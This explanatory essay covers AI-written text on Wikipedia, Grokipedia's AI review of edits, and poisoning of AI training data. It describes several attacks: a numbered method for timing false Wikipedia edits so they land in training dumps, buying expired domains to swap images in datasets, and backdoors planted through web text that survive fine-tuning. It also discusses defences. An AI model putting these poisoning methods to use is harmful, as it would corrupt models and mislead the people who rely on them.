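Nobody knows how much of Wikipedia comes from chatbots. A Princeton study estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-written text. Bayer, in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles "contain significant AI-generated content"*, doubts the figure's reliability. The study used two detectors that often disagreed, and only 45 articles (1.5%) were flagged by both. The researchers had set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before March 2022, but that rate may not hold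 for new articles, which people haven't spent years polishing. Bayer also points out that most of the 45 articles already carried warnings from editors or bots, so Wikipedia's ordinary checks had not missed them entirely.

In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, describes running 3,078 articles by its participants through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month checking them. They found invented sources, the fault they had expected, in only 7% of the flagged articles. In more than two thirds, they found real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information in the sentences citing them. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

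To catch this, somebody has to read each source, not just glance at the footnotes. Reading the sources takes far longer than generating the article did. Wiki Education proposed some of the worst articles for deletion, and other editors saved several of them.

English Wikipedia tightened its rules in stages. In August 2025 it let administrators delete the most obvious AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The criteria were meant to be easy to apply. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* mentions leftover phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations of papers that don't exist, and an article on computer science that cites research on beetles.

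A guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison quotes, told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch, but it didn't stop them from using one to add text to existing articles. Volunteers closed that gap on 20 March 2026, when administrators were struggling with a growing number of AI-related reports, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most supported the change. The guideline now forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

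A ban doesn't remove what is already there. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in force by June 2026, deals with people who have added AI-written text many times:

1. Editors publicly discuss the person's contributions and establish a history of AI use. If the person is blocked, they must have had time to appeal, usually about a week.
2. Any editor may then revert the person's other edits without reviewing them, if their timing and pattern match those that were very likely AI-written. The editor should link to the discussion and invite others to restore anything worth keeping.
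3. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose deleting all of it. An administrator who isn't involved checks the case after five days and deletes the article unless somebody has objected.
4. Anyone can bring the text back, but must first check all of it against its sources and fix what is wrong.

Under the rule, the people who want to keep the text have to check it, rather than those who want to remove it. The rule throws out a person's good contributions with the bad, as does the per-user filter that Meta's researchers tested against trolls, but a Wikipedia editor can restore a removed paragraph years later.

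AI-text detectors can't yet do this job alone. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested them on tasks editors might give a chatbot, such as writing a paragraph or making a sentence more neutral. Detectors trained for the task averaged 78% accuracy, and those without such training averaged 58%. If a detector is right 78% of the time about both human and machine text, and 50 of 1,000 new articles are machine-written, it will flag 39 of the machine-written articles and 209 of the human-written ones, so 84% of its flags will be wrong.

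Pangram seems to be much better than that. It flagged nothing that Wiki Education's students had written between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, but the organisation still treats a flag only as a reason to check the sources. In the second half of 2025, it began warning participants automatically. It had expected about 25% of them to add AI-written text to articles that term, but Pangram detected such text from 5%. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of its students' work had fallen to just above 10% by July 2026, which isn't comparable with the 5% because it includes drafts and exercises. Some students may have learned to disguise machine-written text, and the organisation says it can't measure how much Pangram misses.

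### Could AI companies copy Wikipedia?

An edit and a rating are both small contributions from strangers, but they leave very different traces.

| | Edit to Wikipedia | Rating of a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Everybody | The user and the company |
| What others know about the contributor | A public record of past edits | Nothing |
| What it changes | One page | Possibly answers to many questions |
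| How others can object | Revert it or start a discussion | They can't |
| How to undo it | Restore the earlier version | Train again without it, or go back to an older model |

If Wikipedia falsely claims that a mayor went to prison, readers can check the page's history to see who added the sentence and when. Chatbot users have no such history to check when a chatbot makes the same claim, which may come from a rating or a web page, or may be made up.

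Companies could still borrow several of Wikipedia's methods. They could automatically delete only the ratings that are almost certainly false and send a much larger group of doubtful ones to human reviewers, as Wikipedia does with ClueBot NG and its patrollers. They could retrain without any of a hostile account's ratings, much like Wikipedia's presumptive removal. They could also show users some of each other's ratings and let them object. For questions of fact, they could ignore a thumbs-up unless somebody had checked the answer against a source.

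Some of this would be difficult because a rating usually belongs to a private conversation, and few people would want strangers to review their questions about a rash or a divorce. OpenAssistant avoided the problem because its volunteers wrote their conversations for publication. A company could ask users for permission, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, but those who agree may not be typical.

Wikipedia's editors can also settle many arguments without agreeing on who is right, because they only have to agree on what reliable sources say. That is how they ended the dispute about recessions. People who rate a chatbot's replies have no source to check for whether a reply should have been warmer or shorter. Even where sources exist, editors need shared rules about which ones to trust, and Wikipedia's editors took years to develop theirs. Many editors who supported fringe ideas left or lost their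 accounts during that time.

Wikipedia's volunteers give their time to a free encyclopedia, and might not review feedback for a company that sells subscriptions. The company could pay reviewers instead. They would also have to work faster than Wikipedia's volunteers, who can repair a page completely even if they find a bad edit late. Cursor retrains its coding model about every five hours, so reviewers would have to find a bad signal within that time to keep it out of the next version.

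### Grokipedia: users suggest, an AI decides

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers too left-wing. xAI's language model, Grok, copied or rewrote Wikipedia articles and added material from elsewhere. Readers can't edit the articles themselves, but they can select a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this central reviewer with Wikipedia, where contributors change pages and revert one another directly.

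An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can answer everyone. In the first months of Grok's reviews on Grokipedia, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that Grok accepted 76.5% of suggestions labelled as factual updates in a sample of 34,519 pages. That rate is weak evidence of quality, since nobody checked how many of the accepted changes were true. The public log contained real corrections alongside spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically.

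Relying on one reviewer also means that a single failure can affect every page. On 24 April 2026 Grok stopped deciding on suggestions, and xAI made no announcement. By August DiResta and Robertson had counted 13,002 suggestions waiting, including requests to mention that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that none of the text had changed.

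The log was unreliable too. After Grok rewrote the encyclopedia in March, the site could no longer find the passages that many old suggestions referred to, and it relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. For the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted changes now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. On Wikipedia, by contrast, later edits don't change the record of earlier ones.

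People's role was shrinking even before the freeze. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February Grok was making most of the suggestions as well as approving them. Among the human contributors, 13 people had made 42.6% of the requests, nearly 40,000 in all. So a company can find volunteers for this work, but perhaps not many, and these 13 could not continue without Grok.

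Grokipedia's early volunteers also had different interests from Wikipedia's. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that people had edited on both sites in Grokipedia's first weeks. On Wikipedia, the pages with the most contributors were about people in the news, while on Grokipedia they were about Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin and long-running controversies such as climate change. This difference may partly reflect who tries out a new site.

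Grok also cites sources that Wikipedia's editors would reject. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, but found no citations of either on English Wikipedia. These are a tiny share of Grok's citations. A more common fault may be citing a real source that doesn't support the claim, which Wiki Education also found in its participants' articles. PolitiFact checked a footnote about the death of the singer Feist's father and found that it led to a list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, published while he was still alive.

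After work on Grokipedia resumed in late September, Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, read its article about him for *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). The page was labeled "fact-checked by Grok" but contained 32 errors in 5,600 words. Another Grokipedia article attributed many details of his career to a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors in 700 words, whereas at Grokipedia's rate it would have had four. One biography is a small sample, but Adair knows the subject well enough to check it closely.

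Adair did like that Grok had found details from obscure parts of the internet. By comparison, Wikipedia's article dwelt on minor events and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to fill such gaps. Wiki Education already advises its participants to use chatbots to look for missing topics and sources, but not to write the text. Students in seven of its classes sent in 102 reports on using AI in their Wikipedia work, and 87% of them described it as helpful.

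## Wikipedia and other public pages as training data

When an editor removes a false sentence from Wikipedia, the sentence remains in any copy that AI developers downloaded while it was there. A model trained on one of those copies can learn the sentence years later.

Developers rely heavily on these copies. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential Google language model, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It makes up only about 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger dataset. But Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, suggests that developers include Wikipedia several times because of its quality, which would repeat its errors too.

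### A bad edit at the right moment

Most vandalism disappears so quickly that a randomly timed edit would probably miss the copying. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when to make it:

1. In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day.
2. The attacker works out when the last copying reached the target article. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, and the copy shows which edits came too late to be included.
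3. The attacker assumes that the programs will take the same time to get there again. If they reached the article 9 hours and 40 minutes after starting last time, the attacker plans for that moment.
4. The attacker adds the falsehood shortly beforehand. An editor may remove it ten minutes later, but the copy keeps it.

The researchers could usually predict, to within about an hour, when an article would be copied, and about 32% of the bad edits that editors reverted had lasted longer than that. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. This is much lower than 32% because they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and was still there at the latest possible time.

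The 6.5% is easier to understand as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the copy. To poison that share of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to vandalise every article. With 1,000 well-timed edits, the attacker would get about 65 into the copy. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Getting that many into the copy would take about 3,850 edits.

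The estimate ignores blocks and limits on how fast people can edit, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this from a few accounts. It also assumes the attacker knows the best moment to aim for, which the researchers chose with hindsight. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article. For ethical reasons, Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves and instead used 18 months of past reverts. A deliberate attacker's edits might last longer than ordinary vandalism or be reverted sooner.

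Of the 35 non-English editions the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because copying a small edition takes less time and is easier to predict. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The timing of a false edit matters only if someone will soon remove it. The invented Bicholim conflict was on Wikipedia for about five years, so successive copies of the site could include it without anyone timing the edit.

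### Links to pages that change hands

Publishers of many image datasets distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list is published.

Some of the addresses belong to websites whose owners have stopped paying for the domain name, so anyone can buy it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model then misidentified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

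Publishers can prevent the attack by adding a digital fingerprint of each original picture to the list, so that developers can discard any picture that has changed. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets did so. But developers who use the fingerprints also discard pictures with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of 3.3 million pictures were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their originals exactly. Websites had probably just resized or compressed many of the others.

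### Unpredictable copies and delayed ones

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia, one of which is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors take an average of 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit, it will be on the site for about a tenth of that period, so about 90% of such edits would not be copied. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep putting the edit back from new accounts.

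The other is to hold each copy for a day before publishing it, and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of reverts come within five minutes of the bad edit, and 90% come within a day. A day's delay would therefore leave in the copy 10% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, as well as any errors that nobody notices.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the researchers published it, but there is little sign that it has adopted either defence. In January 2026 it decided to release a new kind of copy and stop the mid-month ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), which gives an attacker one opportunity a month instead of two. The stated aim was to make the system more stable, and the plan includes neither random timing nor a waiting period. Wikimedia Phabricator's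 *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* sets the start for the 1st of the month, so the date is still predictable.

The exact minute when an article is copied may be harder to predict than before. The new system exports a table of current articles that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*), rather than going through the live site article by article. An attacker would need to know when that update happens, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 estimate for this system.

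Developers can also add a delay themselves. Wikimedia publishes each article's full history as well as its current text, so a developer could use the latest version that lasted at least a day. Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies a revert-risk score with each edit, and its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that cautious customers wait for the next version before updating a model.

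The scores would also delay some good edits. In Wikimedia Enterprise's example, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify one cell of a table about the 2024 Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance that the edit would be reverted. Waiting a day for such an edit does a developer almost no harm, so false alarms matter less here than they do for a bot that reverts people's work.

### When nobody can correct the page

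All these defences depend on somebody recognising the error. In August 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, more than a third of the total. A reporter for Quartz described them as English with a put-on Scottish accent. Volunteers deleted most of them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. Anyone who had downloaded it before the deletions still had the old text.

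As early as 2014, a writer for Slate thought the Scots Wikipedia read like English spoken with a Scottish accent, and reported that one editor had wanted to close it, believing it was a joke. But people who can't read Scots can't tell a bad article from a good one. Software is unlikely to help, since a revert-risk model will treat such text as normal if editors have left thousands of these articles alone.

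The Greenlandic Wikipedia had even fewer people to check it. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Wikimedia's language committee explained that it decided to close the edition because most articles were very short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it.

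Larger languages have the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. In this "doom spiral", translation software learns from bad articles, people use the software to write more articles, and the next version learns from those.

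The Greenlandic case shows that the second step happens, since the committee found Google Translate output on the site. The first step is mostly an inference. Developers do train models on small editions, and for some languages Wikipedia is one of the few public sources of text. But to show that the Scots articles made a model's Scots worse, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them and have Scots speakers judge the results.

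The nearest evidence comes from Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*. They ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. The filters removed text in the wrong alphabet and identical or near-identical articles. Together they removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the text, because most of the removed articles were short.

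| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share removed as near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |

Bots wrote many of these articles by putting different place names and numbers into the same sentences. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles because they were exact copies of others, and many of those consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

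Models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on everything, and the weakest editions gained the most. So the repetitive articles helped little and sometimes did harm. But the filters don't check grammar or meaning. An article in bad Scots would pass, because it uses the right alphabet and may not resemble any other article. Tatariya and colleagues put 113 of the languages with the least data in their best category, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. But some of these editions may just contain errors that the filters can't detect.

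Developers can't solve the problem by leaving Wikipedia out. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) finds that in languages with little text online, most translated text on the web was translated by machine. The more languages a sentence appears in, the worse the translations tend to be. Much of this text seems to be low-quality English translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

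### Search results or training?

Some people put falsehoods online specifically to mislead AI systems. In 2026 a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the technology reporters who were best at eating hot dogs, and ranked himself first. He made up everything on the page, including the championship he based the ranking on. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes him as saying that Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating his claims within 24 hours.

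Despite that title, the chatbots almost certainly hadn't trained on the page. Training and releasing a model takes much longer than a day. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question, then write an answer based on the pages they find. This doesn't change the model, and if the page disappears, the false answer probably will too.

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood it learned in training long after the page has gone, or one it has just found through live web search. To tell which, a tester can ask the same question with search turned off. Live search also helps Wikipedia's editors, because a chatbot that looks up an article gets their latest corrections.

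Most of the successes that poisoners celebrate seem to involve search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, mentions that Google's AI Overviews, which also summarise search results, described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese.

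The distinction between training data and search results also applies to propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it writes mainly for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Several cited the network's articles as sources, which suggests that they found the claims by searching the web.

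Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. The results are hard to compare because the questions differed, and some of NewsGuard's were deliberately leading. Neither study shows that the network has changed what a model learns in training.

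Poisoning a model through web text is nevertheless possible in principle. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether the later stages of training remove what a model has learned from poisoned web text. It also explains that attackers might prefer this route because companies often check the data for the later stages by hand, but there is too much web text to check. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites two earlier studies in which behaviour planted in a small fraction of the web text survived both training on example answers and DPO. In all these experiments the researchers controlled the training data, whereas a propagandist has to get past a company's filters without seeing them.

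### Protests by contributors

People whose work AI companies use have also tried to spoil or withdraw it. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some contributors deleted their most popular answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

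The protest had little chance of keeping the answers from AI companies. Contributors had published them under a licence that lets others reuse them with credit, and Stack Overflow had for years offered the whole site for download. Good answers stay in the downloaded copies even if their authors want to withdraw them, much as vandalism stays in copies of Wikipedia after editors remove it from the site. If the deletions had stood, they would mainly have hurt programmers looking for help.

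A campaign called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with a more aggressive aim, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that website owners hide links in their pages that only the programs collecting training data are likely to follow. The links lead to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors. An anonymous source told The Register that the people behind the campaign work for major American AI companies.

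Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of this code has affected a model. For that to happen, the programs have to follow the links and the code has to get through the companies' filters. An endless supply from one source may be easy to filter out once a company has recognised it. A company can also run code to see whether it works, which makes code easier to check than a false claim about an obscure subject.

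A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, also started in January, had 46,000 followers by August. That shows how much interest there is, but most followers of a Reddit group never post.

### How few people it takes

Coordinated contributors can have a large effect if they choose a narrow aim. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic worked out how many are needed. In their main example, freelancers on a job platform want its software to recognise a particular skill in their CVs:

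1. The group agrees on a signal that hardly anyone else uses, such as an unusual symbol between certain words.
2. Each member adds the signal to their CV and lists the skill.
3. The platform trains its software on everyone's CVs, and the software learns that the signal goes with the skill.
4. From then on, the software assigns the skill to any CV that contains the signal.

If the software learns perfectly from the data it gets, the share of CVs with the signal for which step 4 works is at least

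1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of all CVs, and ξ is the share of other people's CVs that already contain the signal. Δ measures how strongly those CVs point to a different skill, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose 1,000 of a million freelancers take part, so α is 0.1%, and Δ is 1, the worst case. If ten of the other 999,000 people happen to use the same symbol, the signal works at least 99% of the time, because the software learns from 1,000 examples that support the group and ten that don't. If 500 others use it, the guarantee falls to 50%, and if 1,000 do, there is no guarantee. The size of the platform matters only because more people may use the signal by chance on a larger one.

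The researchers tested this on tens of thousands of real CVs, training a language model similar to BERT more than 2,000 times. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups could control the model's answers to CVs that contained the signal. This fits Souly and colleagues' results with backdoors, whose trigger phrases also don't appear in ordinary text.

The same formula gives a small group no guarantee that it can make a model worse in general. Poison Fountain's faulty code, for example, competes with a large amount of correct code that does the same things, which makes ξ large.

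The theory also leaves out much of what makes real campaigns difficult. A platform that notices the symbol can delete it. Groups may also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to this case, where the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) discusses free-riding, an old problem for unions, in which people benefit from work they leave to others. In the CV example, a freelancer could wait until the trick works and only then add the symbol.

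### Sabotage or bargaining

The strongest case for poisoning training data comes from people who believe that companies took their work without permission and left them no other way to object. SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, a reposted article, compares poisoning to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. On this view, breaking a rule isn't always wrong. It is also unclear whether poisoning is legal. People who do it may be breaking computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain, and are probably breaking AI companies' terms of service. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to guard against poisoning.

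Critics object that poisoning data harms other people, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of this. The objection is strongest when people directly use what is being poisoned. The reposted article lists editing Wikipedia among the easy ways to poison data, but a false edit misleads readers immediately and takes up volunteers' time, whether or not a model ever learns it. Spoiling one's own website, or a page that only data-collecting programs will find, does much less harm to other people.

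Wilkowski accepts that people can fool AI systems fairly easily, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. Tricking a search engine into presenting a Cantonese-speaking cat as real embarrasses the search engine's owner, but doesn't get any artists paid.

To bargain, a group needs a demand that the company can meet and a way to stop its action once the company meets it. A *data strike*, in which people withhold their contributions until they get better terms, has both. The freelancers' signal does too, since the group can stop using it at any time, although the model will respond to it until the platform retrains. Poison Fountain's stated aim is to do damage, so it offers the companies nothing to negotiate over. Poison is also hard to remove once it has spread. If Stack Overflow's contributors had filled the site with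 subtly wrong answers and then won all their demands, the wrong answers would still be in every copy made during the dispute.
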